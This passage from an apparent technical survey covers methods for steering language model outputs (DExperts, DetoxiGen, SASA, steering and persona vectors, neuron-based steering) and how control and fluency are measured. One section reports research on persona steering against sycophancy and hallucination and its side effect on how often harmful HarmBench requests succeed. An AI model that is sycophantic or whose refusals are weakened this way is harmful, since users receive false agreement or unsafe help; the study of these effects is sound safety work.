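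A ratio without an upper limit can promote absurd words. At α = 3.2, the value used for sentiment, DExperts multiplies a word's base probability by almost 1,600 if the word is ten times as likely under the expert as under the anti-expert. A word with a base probability of one in ten thousand would then compete with the most natural choices. DExperts therefore first applies top-*k* or nucleus sampling to the base model and sets the logits of all excluded tokens to minus infinity, so the expert and anti-expert can only reorder words that are already plausible under the base model.

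### Turning a negative opening positive

For sentiment control, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the expert and anti-expert on fewer than 5,000 film reviews each and used them to steer the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large. The prompts came from ordinary web pages. GPT-2 had written 12 or 13 positive continuations out of 25 for each neutral prompt and none for each negative prompt. The table shows the percentage of positive continuations when the goal was positive text.

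| Method | Neutral prompts (%) | Negative prompts (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 50.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 |
| PPLM | 52.7 | 8.7 | 142.1 |
| CTRL | 61.8 | 18.9 | 43.8 |
| GeDi | 86.0 | 26.8 | 58.4 |
| Expert alone, no base model | 79.8 | 43.8 | 64.3 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.7 | 4.4 | 46.0 |
| DExperts, small helpers | 94.6 | 31.6 | 42.1 |
| DExperts, large helpers | 94.5 | 36.4 | 45.8 |

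DExperts nearly always succeeded on neutral prompts, but it failed to turn almost two thirds of negative prompts positive. The expert alone did better, turning 43.8% of negative prompts positive, but it tended to turn every text into a film review. The task needed both the expert and the anti-expert. With only the anti-expert, DExperts turned 4.4% of negative prompts positive, because text can become less negative without becoming positive.

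DExperts found it easier to steer positive prompts toward negative text than the reverse, and 64% of those continuations were negative. Liu and colleagues suggest that a positive opening is easier to turn negative than a negative one is to turn positive.

The classifier that scored these texts was trained on the same collection of film reviews as the expert and anti-expert, which may have favoured DExperts. However, GeDi did slightly worse when the researchers retrained it on that collection. Human judges also found DExperts' continuations of negative prompts more positive, more fluent and more relevant than those of PPLM, CTRL, GeDi or plain GPT-2.

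The same arithmetic can transfer the effects of chat tuning as well as tone. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 as the expert and its untuned version as the anti-expert, with α = 1. Steering the untuned 70-billion-parameter model this way closed 88% of the average performance gap between it and its own chat version. It closed less of the gap on arithmetic word problems, where accuracy rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, compared with 51.8% for the chat version.

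### What a second model costs

Krause and colleagues measured how much time steering adds when guiding GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues did the same for GPT-2 Large, timing continuations of 20 tokens.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, seconds per token | GPT-2 Large, seconds per 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.060 | 0.094 |
| GeDi | 0.095 | 0.276 |
| DExperts, small helpers | – | 0.186 |
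| DExperts, large helpers | – | 0.334 |
| PPLM | 3.116 | 25.39 |

GPT-2 XL would take about 15 seconds to generate 256 tokens unsteered, 24 seconds with GeDi and 13 minutes with PPLM. GeDi increased generation time by 58% in the first test but nearly tripled it in the second, probably in part because the second test's base model was half as large while GeDi's helper model stayed the same size.

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, found a much larger slowdown when they replicated DExperts on the smallest GPT-2. Each continuation took 2.0 seconds instead of 0.2. Running three models of equal size should take about three times as long as running one, so their software may explain much of the difference.

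The helpers can be quick to train. The small sentiment expert took 34 seconds on one graphics card, and the large one took just over three minutes. The large non-toxic expert, trained on 1.4 million comments, took more than 14 hours.

### Using the base model as its own helper

DetoxiGen, which Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, keeps one model in memory instead of the three that DExperts needs. Its anti-expert, called the detoxifier, is the frozen base model with 100 trained vectors in front of the prompt, or 128,000 trained parameters for GPT-2 Large. The vectors are trained only on toxic comments, so that the model continues any prompt in a toxic way. The design saves memory more than time, because the base model still has to run twice for every token, once with the vectors and once without.

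DetoxiGen subtracts probabilities instead of logits:

*p*new = *p*base + α · (*p*base − *p*toxic).

It sets negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1, then rescales them to add up to one. With the anti-expert's probabilities from the meal example and α = 5, the value the researchers chose, the raw results are 2.0 for "good", 0.3 for "long" and −1.3 for "awful". The final probabilities are 0.77, 0.23 and 0. Subtraction can therefore rule out a word, which multiplying by a ratio never does. At α = 5, it rules out any word whose probability under the detoxifier is more than 1.2 times its probability under the base model.

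On 1,000 test prompts, DetoxiGen reduced toxicity from 0.499 to 0.254 when GPT-2 Large served as its own detoxifier, but only to 0.340 with a detoxifier made from the smallest GPT-2. Toxicity here is the highest Perspective API score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. DExperts lost little or no effectiveness when its helper models were small. A likely reason is that DExperts compares two models of the same size, so their shared weaknesses cancel. DetoxiGen compares the detoxifier directly with the base model, and if the two differ in size, some of the difference between them is unrelated to toxicity.

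Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, also do without a second model. Their method, self-disciplined autoregressive sampling or SASA, relies on the base model's own hidden activations to separate toxic from non-toxic text. The researchers ran about two million labelled comments through the model and recorded the final vector *g* for each. From the average vectors of the two groups, μ₁ for non-toxic and μ₂ for toxic, and the spread Σ that both groups share, a formula gives the dividing boundary without any gradient training:

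*w* = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2,  *b* = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2,  margin = *w* · (*g* − *b*) / ‖*w*‖.

The margin is the distance from the boundary, positive on the non-toxic side. At each step, SASA computes the margin the text would have with each plausible next token, converts these margins into shares with a softmax, and adds β times each token's share to its logit. If the margins for "good", "long" and "awful" are 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, their shares are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Setting β = 5 then changes their base probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.81, 0.16 and 0.03. With more candidates the shares are smaller, which helps explain why the experiments used values of β up to 500.

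Ko and colleagues prove that this rule gives the best possible trade-off between a high average share and a small KL divergence from the base model. The proof covers one token at a time. SASA scores the text up to the candidate and doesn't estimate how the text will end, so it is closer to weighted decoding than to FUDGE.

The main comparison was with RAD, a reward-model method. On prompts likely to provoke toxic text, SASA lowered the toxicity of Llama-2-7B from 0.87 to 0.43 at a perplexity of 7.2, while RAD reached 0.48 at 7.3. On ordinary prompts, RAD had the better trade-off between toxicity and perplexity. It lowered the toxicity of GPT-2 Large to 0.11 at a perplexity of about 10, while SASA reached 0.19 at that perplexity and went lower only at higher ones. SASA was faster, adding 7% to the running time on Llama-2-7B, while RAD added 93%.

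Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Unsteered GPT-2 Large has a toxicity of 0.527 in the DExperts paper, 0.385 in *TRACE* and 0.327 in the SASA paper, all on non-toxic prompts from the same collection. Ko and colleagues point out that Perspective API changes over time.

### Calculating the future with a simpler model

Two methods from 2025 calculate the sum over all continuations exactly, but for a much simpler model than the one they steer. *TRACE Back from the Future* uses a hidden Markov model, which is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states. The current state alone determines the probabilities of the current word and of the next state. The researchers train this model on text generated by the base model, so that it roughly imitates the base model.

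The attribute classifier must be simple too. It gives every token in the vocabulary a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and a text's score is the product of its weights. The estimate for a text up to and including the candidate token is then

(product of the weights so far) × Σ *p*(state) · (expected product of future weights from that state),

where the sum runs over the hidden states. Because the future depends only on the current state, the program can work out the last factor backward from the end of the text. It does this once, before generation starts, and stores the results in a table.

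TRACE added about 10% to generation time, and training for a new attribute took at most about ten seconds. It lowered the toxicity of GPT-2 Large from 0.385 to 0.163, while perplexity rose from 25.6 to 29.8. The word weights are a crude classifier, since "awful" has the same weight in "not awful at all" as anywhere else, and in direct tests they classified toxicity less accurately than a neural network. TRACE's good results suggest that calculating well how the text might continue can make up for this.

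The hidden Markov model can miss relevant context. A word such as "season" should be more likely after "they fired the coach after just one" than if the sentence were about an employee, but the hidden Markov model gave nearly the same predictions for both. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the base model's hidden activations to estimate the current state, and uses the hidden Markov model only to predict what follows. This improved next-token predictions, cutting perplexity by 60%, but toxicity fell only from 0.163 to 0.152. On a test that required given keywords to appear, both versions succeeded every time, while FUDGE succeeded 47% of the time.

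*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler method, SWAI, which uses no helper model. SWAI counts how often each token occurs in texts labelled as having or lacking the attribute, then turns the counts into a score that adjusts for rare words. At each generation step, it adds a constant to the logits of the highest-scoring tokens among those the base model considers most likely.

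GPT-4o judged whether texts by Llama-3.1-8B had the intended reading level or politeness, each with three possible classes.

| Method | Reading level (%) | Politeness (%) | Perplexity, politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1 | 56.7 | 18.6 |
| GeDi | 39.0 | 22.1 | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 35.1 | 68.8 | 15.6 |
| SWAI | 84.5 | 77.2 | 25.9 |

SWAI's lead on reading level is probably exaggerated. For DExperts, the intended and judged levels agreed exactly as much as chance would predict, as if every text had come out at the same level, which suggests the baseline was badly configured. Prompting was also at a disadvantage because the model had not been trained to follow instructions. On politeness, SWAI had a smaller lead over DExperts and higher perplexity. In a third test, on toxicity, DExperts had the better F1 score (0.585 against SWAI's 0.552).

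### Matching vocabularies and access to logits

FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts combine the outputs of two or more models token by token, so the models must divide text into the same tokens. Otherwise, the same position in each model's list of scores might stand for "meal" in one model and "ing" in another. A developer can switch to a larger base model from the same family without retraining the small models, but switching to another family usually requires new ones.

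Models with different vocabularies are hard to combine. *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (2025) lets models take turns until their texts agree, but this worked poorly with random sampling. Suppose one model draws the German word "eine" and the other draws the shorter "ein". The second model must then add an "e". If its vocabulary also contains "eine" as a single token, the two pieces probably never appeared side by side in its training data, so it gives the "e" a very low probability.

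Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, combine models that use different tokens by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, the unit in which computers store characters. Their program finds all the valid token sequences that fit the text so far and adds up the probabilities of those that continue with the same byte. All models share the same 256 bytes, so an expert from one family can steer a base model from another. The conversion needs little extra computation at each step, but writing a text byte by byte takes many more steps than writing it token by token.

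The second requirement is access to the base model's logits or probabilities, though partial access can be enough. OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 revealed only the 100 most likely tokens, and DExperts still reduced toxicity about as much as it had with GPT-2, since it discards unlikely tokens anyway. For GPT-3.5 only the top five were available, and proxy-tuning still improved its answers about recent events. SASA and DetoxiGen need more access, because SASA reads hidden activations and DetoxiGen feeds trained vectors into the model. If a service returns only text, users can change the prompt or choose among several outputs, but they can't apply any of these methods.

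## Can a fixed direction inside the model carry an attribute?

SASA uses a direction in the base model's activations to measure how toxic a text is, and corrects the logits accordingly. A steering vector instead moves the activations along such a direction. PPLM also moves activations, but it computes new gradients for every token. A developer usually computes a steering vector once, before generation, so each token needs only an addition.

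### Subtracting two averages

The developer runs two groups of texts through the model, one with the wanted attribute and one without, and records each text's activation at a chosen layer. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, give the standard recipe:

*v* = *μ*wanted − *μ*unwanted,  *h* ← *h* + α · *v*.

Here the two *μ*'s are the average activations of the two groups, *h* is the activation at the current token and α is the steering strength.

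Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there are only two. Two positive reviews have activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). Two negative reviews have (0, 2) and (2, 4), which average (1, 3). The steering vector is the difference, (3, −1). If the text in progress has activation (1, 2), adding the vector at strength 1 moves it to (4, 1), and a strength of −1 moves it the other way, to (−2, 3). A strength of 4 moves it to (13, −2), far from all four reviews, where the later layers may produce nonsense.

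As in contrastive training, the subtraction cancels what the two groups share but keeps every consistent difference. If the positive reviews were also longer, for example, the vector would probably push the model toward longer texts.

The effect of adding *v* depends on which layers come after it. At the last layer, leaving aside a normalisation step, adding *v* changes each word's logit by the same amount in every context. Suppose it adds 0.8 for "good", nothing for "long" and −0.5 for "awful". The probabilities from the meal example then change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.72, 0.20 and 0.08, which a fixed list of word scores could also achieve. Most methods therefore add the vector at a middle layer so that the remaining layers can adapt its effect to the context, although this also makes the result harder to predict.

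### Taking the contrast from prompts

Sorting the texts into two groups usually relies on labels, but a model that can express an attribute on request can supply the contrast itself. *VSPO* (2026) traces the idea to two early methods, Activation Addition and Contrastive Activation Addition, which took their vectors from contrasting prompts or examples.

Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, go further and compute a new contrast for every token. Their method acts on attention heads, the parallel units that make up a transformer's attention step. It has three steps:

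1. The model reads the text so far twice, once after a prefix announcing that the text is toxic and once after a prefix announcing that it is polite.
2. For each head, the controller subtracts the output after the polite prefix from the output after the toxic one. The difference, Δ, is the direction in which the toxic prefix pushes that head.
3. The model reads the text again without a prefix. The controller subtracts a multiple of Δ from each head's output at the last token, then rescales the outputs so that their combined length stays the same.

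The multiple is

(1 + ‖Δ‖)^0.4 · (1 + max(0, *s*))^0.6,

where *s* is the cosine similarity between the head's current output and its output at the end of the toxic prefix. If Δ has length 1 and the similarity is 0.5, the controller subtracts 1.68 times Δ. If Δ has length 0.1 and there is no similarity, it subtracts 1.04 times Δ. The correction is therefore strongest in heads that react strongly to the toxic prefix.

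Leong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Large with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of openings from English web text. Toxicity in the table is the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over the prompts. Self-debiasing, an earlier method, uses the same toxic prefix but changes the output probabilities instead of the activations.

| Method | Toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Perplexity, toxic prompts |
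|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 0.457 | 0.759 | 11.9 |
| Self-debiasing, strongest setting | 0.355 | 0.623 | 23.3 |
| Toxification reversal | 0.329 | 0.607 | 13.8 |
| GeDi | 0.387 | 0.430 | 47.4 |
| DExperts | 0.292 | 0.492 | 13.6 |

Toxification reversal removed slightly more toxicity than self-debiasing and raised perplexity far less. This suggests that contrasting prompts harms fluency less when it is done inside the model than at the output. DExperts did better than both, but it needs two additional trained models.

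Leong and colleagues dispute that last comparison. They trained the toxicity classifier on other texts from the same collection, and when they checked outputs by hand, they found that it more often missed toxicity in texts from DExperts and GeDi. In a random sample of 50 comparisons with DExperts, human judges found toxification reversal less toxic 18.8% of the time and more toxic 9.4% of the time, and the rest were ties. This result casts doubt on DExperts' lead but doesn't reverse it, because there were so many ties and the three judges showed only fair agreement.

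### Choosing heads, and a vector for each input

Toxification reversal changes every attention head. An earlier method, inference-time intervention (ITI), adds a fixed vector only to the heads whose outputs best predict the attribute. But a head's output can predict toxicity without causing it, for example because it reflects a topic that is common in the toxic examples.

*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks heads by an estimated probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the probability that a text would be toxic if a head had a certain feature and would not be toxic if the head lacked that feature. Nobody can observe the same text both ways, so the method estimates a lower bound from recorded activations. A small network summarises what the heads have in common, such as topic and style, so that the estimate can allow for it. Wang and colleagues do not claim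 that this fully identifies the causes.

The next table gives average toxicity scores from the classifier Detoxify on ParaDetox, a set of toxic sentences paired with non-toxic human rewrites. Both methods used those pairs to compute their vectors.

| Model | Unsteered | ITI | CausalDetox | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, CausalDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.475 | 0.379 | 0.364 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
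| Vicuna-7B | 0.387 | 0.358 | 0.348 | 12.9 | 13.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.310 | 0.283 | 0.248 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.456 | 0.435 | 0.381 | 12.2 | 12.9 |

CausalDetox beat ITI on all four models, by between 0.01 and 0.05. For Llama and Vicuna, the gain is smaller than the variation reported for either method. Two people also rated 60 Llama texts per method, drawn from three datasets. Their average toxicity rating was 0.240 without steering, 0.203 with ITI and 0.184 with CausalDetox, so the two methods differ by about one text in 60.

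CausalDetox can also build a separate vector for each input, on the theory that a slur and a veiled insult call for different corrections. It finds the 256 training examples most similar to the input and averages their toxic–non-toxic differences, weighting the closest most heavily. It then mixes 75% of this local vector with 25% of the fixed, global one. On sentences derived from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written hate speech, the global vector alone lowered Llama's toxicity from 0.250 to 0.183. The mixed vector lowered it further to 0.173 but raised perplexity from 13.0 to 14.8, so most of the reduction came from a single fixed direction per head. The local version must also search the training examples for every input.

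Steering strength has a much larger effect than either refinement. When Wang and colleagues steered 18 of Mistral's heads on ParaDetox, raising α from 2 to 5 cut toxicity from 0.289 to 0.046. But the resulting text hardly made sense, with perplexity rising from 9.5 to 71.8 and fluency falling from 1.79 to 0.30 on a three-point scale.

### Leaving harmless text alone

A fixed vector changes the activations at every token, even in text that needs no steering, such as a recipe. Two earlier methods make the intervention conditional. CAST applies the vector only when the current activation resembles the unwanted condition, and DSAS scales it according to a small classifier's output. But when either method applies the vector, it does so to every number in the activation. Fereidouni and colleagues' method, GAPS, adds two gates that control the steering for each number separately.

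One gate, fixed in advance, keeps only the numbers that reliably differ between toxic and non-toxic texts. With 700 examples of each kind, it keeps a number if a random toxic text has less than about a 39% chance, or more than about a 61% chance, of scoring higher on it than a random non-toxic text.

The other gate operates at every token. It models each number's values in the two groups as bell curves, and steers a number only if its current value is more probable under the unwanted group's curve. In the two-number example, the averages were (4, 2) for positive reviews and (1, 3) for negative ones, with equal spread, so the dividing line is 2.5 for both numbers. At (1, 2), the first number is on the negative side and the second is already on the positive side. With α = 1, GAPS changes only the first and moves the text to (4, 2), the positive average. The full vector would overshoot to (4,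 1).

Fereidouni and colleagues generated ten continuations for each test prompt and measured the share that a classifier labeled toxic. For each method, they tried many steering strengths and reported the lowest toxicity among those that kept perplexity on Wikipedia text within 5% of the unsteered model's and performance on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, within 3%.

| Method | Gemma-3 4B, toxic (%) | Gemma perplexity | Qwen-3 1.7B, toxic (%) | Qwen perplexity |
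|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52 | 16.06 | 6.42 | 13.43 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 15.88 | 3.56 | 14.00 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14 | 15.70 | 2.12 | 14.02 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 15.76 | 4.06 | 13.80 |
| DSAS with the per-token gate only | 1.26 | 15.29 | 1.86 | 14.08 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48 | 16.54 | 2.32 | 14.07 |

The per-token gate accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the fixed gate helped DSAS on Gemma but slightly hurt it on Qwen. The 0.48% is the best result from a search over strengths, so it might be somewhat higher on new prompts, but every method in the table got the same search. The side effects were small by design. On Gemma, the average probability of the correct MMLU answer fell from 0.586 to 0.569.

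The gates did less well at removing a concept. The experimenters steered the models away from seven concepts, including football and babies, and used GPT-4o-mini to check whether each concept still appeared. With DSAS on Gemma, concepts appeared 68% as often as without steering, and GAPS lowered this only to 53%.

### Vectors for character traits

In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which apply the same idea to traits such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong. The contrast again comes from prompts. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) combines 20 prompts with five phrasings of an instruction to show the trait, which gives 100 responses per trait. This method needs no labelled texts, but the model must follow the instruction. According to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the standard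 procedure fails for some traits, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model can still bring them out.

A developer can subtract a persona vector during generation, as with toxicity, or add it during fine-tuning. Adding it, a method called preventative steering, supplies an unwanted trait such as sycophancy while the model trains on data that would teach that trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the weights need to change less to fit the data. The developer removes the vector after training, which ideally leaves a model without the trait.

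In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) examined the side effects of preventative steering when the training data are harmless. They recommend the method because it preserves MMLU accuracy. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also preserves a model's refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data that teach sycophancy or hallucination (inventing facts), then measured how often harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark succeeded.

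| Model | Trait | Trait after steering (%) | Attacks that succeed, no steering (%) | Attacks that succeed, steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

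Fine-tuning without steering had raised the trait scores to 89–100%, so preventative steering at its highest strength only partly suppressed the traits. The hallucination vector affected refusals far more than hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had made the models less likely to refuse and that the steering counteracted this.

Steering also had unwelcome side effects. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, sycophancy steering left the HarmBench result unchanged but raised compliance with unsafe prompts from another test, XSTest, from 42% to 59%. MMLU and coherence scores barely changed in any of these cases, so they would not have revealed the side effects. Each figure comes from a single training run, which makes small changes such as Llama's rise from 8.2% to 11.9% uncertain.

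Subtracting the vector during generation brought both traits below 6% on all three models. However, Tang and colleagues subtracted it from the original models, where the traits started at 4% to 34%, so the figures don't show which use works better. In one case, subtraction also reduced coherence, with Llama's falling to 40% at the highest strength of the hallucination vector.

### One vector, four tasks

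A popular explanation of why steering works is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each high-level concept as a direction in its activations. If so, moving further along a direction should strengthen its concept, and adding two directions should produce both concepts.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) built a counterexample to each. In one experiment, he used gradient descent to train a single vector that steers a language model toward a different task at each of four strengths. Each strength steers only for its own task, and one of the tasks is negative sentiment. In the other experiment, two vectors each steer for one task, but their sum steers for an unrelated third task.

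A small calculation shows how strength can select a behaviour. Neurons in later layers respond to their input roughly as a threshold does, staying near zero until it is high enough. Let *s* be the strength of the vector, and suppose three such neurons together compute

max(0, *s* − 1) − 2 · max(0, *s* − 2) + max(0, *s* − 3).

The result is 0 at a strength of 1, rises to 1 at a strength of 2, and returns to 0 at 3 and above. If this sum triggers negative sentiment, doubling the strength from 2 to 4 switches the sentiment off. Other groups of neurons with different thresholds could respond to the same vector at other strengths. Hewitt's trained vector may not work exactly this way, but a network's design allows it.

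One objection is that Hewitt searched for strange vectors, and that a plain difference of averages would behave better. Hewitt replies that averages in a space of thousands of dimensions are also strange, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while preserving quality. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks some vectors are more natural should define "natural" and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt grants that some directions may be truly linear. The experiments show that linearity can fail in ordinary language models, but not how often it fails for vectors that developers actually use.

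Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that a vector's effect varied widely between inputs for every behaviour they tested, and on some inputs it was the opposite of what was intended. Some vectors had partly captured incidental features of the examples, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Gao (2026) addresses the same instability in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, proposing that an input responds to steering only if its activation lies in a sensitive sector around a central axis.

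Shukla (2026), in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested whether steering vectors for 950 concepts contain the matching features of a sparse autoencoder. Across four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B, the matching feature ranked in the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. Successful steering is therefore poor evidence about how the model represents a concept. The result doesn't prove that the vectors lack the concepts, because the autoencoder may have divided them up badly.

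Adding persona vectors together also fails for some pairs of traits. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, some pairs interfered destructively, but only when the model showed neither trait by default and steering could bring out each one. The paper argues that users cannot treat traits as independently adjustable.

### Neurons as ready-made vectors

Research on individual neurons also supports the view that directions can be meaningful. Each neuron in a transformer block's feed-forward network has an output vector that stays fixed after training. When the neuron is active, it adds this vector, multiplied by its activation, to the hidden state. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off.

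Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, used these output vectors to steer open-weight models. They had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of them and the words their outputs promote. The chosen vectors steered about as well as trained methods, without additional training or labelled examples. The method still needs knowledge about the attribute, which here came from the descriptions and from Claude.

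This result is surprising because researchers had largely given up on single neurons, many of which fire on several unrelated inputs. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what a neuron adds. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for John the Evangelist, the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

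Two other groups reached compatible conclusions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons are sparse and predictable, and can be described concisely. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about a hundred neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. In a task that required getting from a city to its state and then to the state capital, small sets of neurons handled individual steps, and steering them changed the answer.

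A recent case shows how little separates a steering vector from a change to the weights. GPT-6 Astra, asked to improve the mathematics of the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B, found that it tended to get stuck in loops, and edited its feed-forward weights. Zhi Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, showed that the edit amounts to steering. Adding a product of two vectors, *d* and *r*, to a weight matrix *W* gives

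(*W* + *d r*ᵀ) *x* = *W x* + (*r* · *x*) *d*,

so the new weights push every input *x* along the fixed direction *d*, with a strength *r* · *x* that depends on the input. Astra had computed the direction from short made-up texts with and without repetition, which worked better than using Qwen's own outputs.

### What the two results allow

Hewitt's experiments and the neuron findings are compatible because they concern different vectors at different strengths. Training shaped a neuron's output vector together with the layers that use it, and the model uses that vector only at the strengths the neuron normally produces. Within that range, the vector plausibly has a fairly stable meaning. Hewitt's vectors came from a search over all possible directions and strengths, most of which the model may never produce on its own. The neuron results don't show that a neuron's vector keeps its meaning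 when a developer multiplies it far beyond its usual range or adds several such vectors together.

A difference of averages falls between these cases. It comes from activations that the model produced, but the model may not use the difference itself as a unit, and the developer chooses the strength. The evidence supports using such a vector as a control at tested strengths and in tested combinations. It doesn't show that the vector is the model's concept of toxicity, or that doubling the strength will double the effect. In the CausalDetox tests on Qwen-7B, doubling the strength on 72 heads raised toxicity from 0.411 to 0.439.

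## How is control measured, and do reported results hold up?

At its strongest setting, CausalDetox removed most of Mistral's toxicity but produced text that hardly made sense. A toxicity score alone would have ranked that setting first, so researchers usually report control together with fluency and diversity. The three can favour different systems, as they did when Lorandi and Belz re-tested twelve systems under the same conditions. These are five of their results for topic control:

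| System | Control accuracy (%) | Distinct-3 (%) | Perplexity | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 84.3 | 76.5 | 152.5 | 11.1 |
| GeDi | 84.0 | 89.1 | 112.4 | 11.5 |
| PPLM | 72.1 | 66.9 | 28.0 | 13.1 |
| CAT-PAW | 62.0 | 70.3 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
| CTRL | 40.6 | 8.5 | 17.9 | 15.0 |

Prior CTG steers GPT-2 with prefixes taken from a learned map of attributes, and CAT-PAW varies how strongly an attribute model influences each token. SLOR is a fluency score, and higher is better. Prior CTG had the best control and GeDi the most variety. CTRL had the best fluency on both measures, but its text usually missed the topic.

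### How each score can mislead

Control accuracy is overestimated when the classifier that evaluates the text resembles the one that steered it. Suppose both learned from the same film reviews that "cinematic" signals praise. Steering can then put the word into a complaint, and the evaluating classifier will count the complaint as positive. Even different classifiers tend to make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same texts.

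Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) found in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* that repeated passages give a text a lower, and therefore better, perplexity score without improving the text. They also found that short texts tend to score worse than long ones and that punctuation can change the score considerably. Steered text is especially prone to repetition, as CoCon's samples showed. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), perplexity did not match the coherence of steered outputs.

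A string of random words would get a nearly perfect Distinct-*n*. The score also tends to fall as more text is counted, because longer texts and larger collections repeat more. This explains part of CTRL's low score in the re-test, where it could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 50 for Prior CTG. But GeDi could write 100 tokens and still had the highest Distinct-3, helped by a setting that penalises repetition.

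The three scores together still describe a system at only one steering strength. Liu and colleagues therefore plotted sentiment against fluency for DExperts at steering strengths (α) from −3.4 to 3.4. They chose 3.2 because the curve was flattening there, with further losses of fluency bringing smaller and smaller gains in control. Comparing two systems fairly would require a curve for each, since otherwise one may look better only because its developers chose a stronger setting.

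### A fluency score that allows for rare words

Perplexity also penalises a sentence for mentioning something unusual. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, corrects for this by subtracting how improbable the words are on their own:

SLOR(*S*) = (1/|*S*|) · [ln *p*M(*S*) − ln *p*u(*S*)].

Here |*S*| is the number of tokens in the sentence, *p*M(*S*) is the probability a language model gives the sentence, and *p*u(*S*) is the product of the tokens' probabilities without any context. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (Kann, Rothe and Filippova, 2018) gives the example that a sentence about Tuvalu should not count as less fluent than one about France just because texts mention Tuvalu less often.

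Suppose the first five words of "She spent the winter in France" and "She spent the winter in Tuvalu" have a total log-probability of −15 in context and −35 on their own. Suppose also that "France" has a probability of 1 in 100 in context and 1 in 10,000 on its own, and that for "Tuvalu" these probabilities are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The sentences then have perplexities of 26 and 57, but both have a SLOR of 4.1 because context makes each name a hundred times more likely.

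In the sentiment re-test, the two measures ranked the systems differently. The ranks below are out of 11, with each of the two prompted chat models counted twice, once with a bare instruction and once with added examples. BOLT adds a trained bias to the logits.

| System | Perplexity | Rank | SLOR | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 17.0 | 1 | 13.2 | 1 |
| PPLM | 29.9 | 2 | 12.9 | 3 |
| DExperts | 64.9 | 4 | 11.9 | 7 |
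| Prior CTG | 74.6 | 5 | 12.0 | 6 |
| GeDi | 98.9 | 6 | 11.6 | 9 |
| Llama 2, with examples | 1,481 | 9 | 12.6 | 5 |
| Falcon, instruction only | 1,911 | 10 | 12.7 | 4 |

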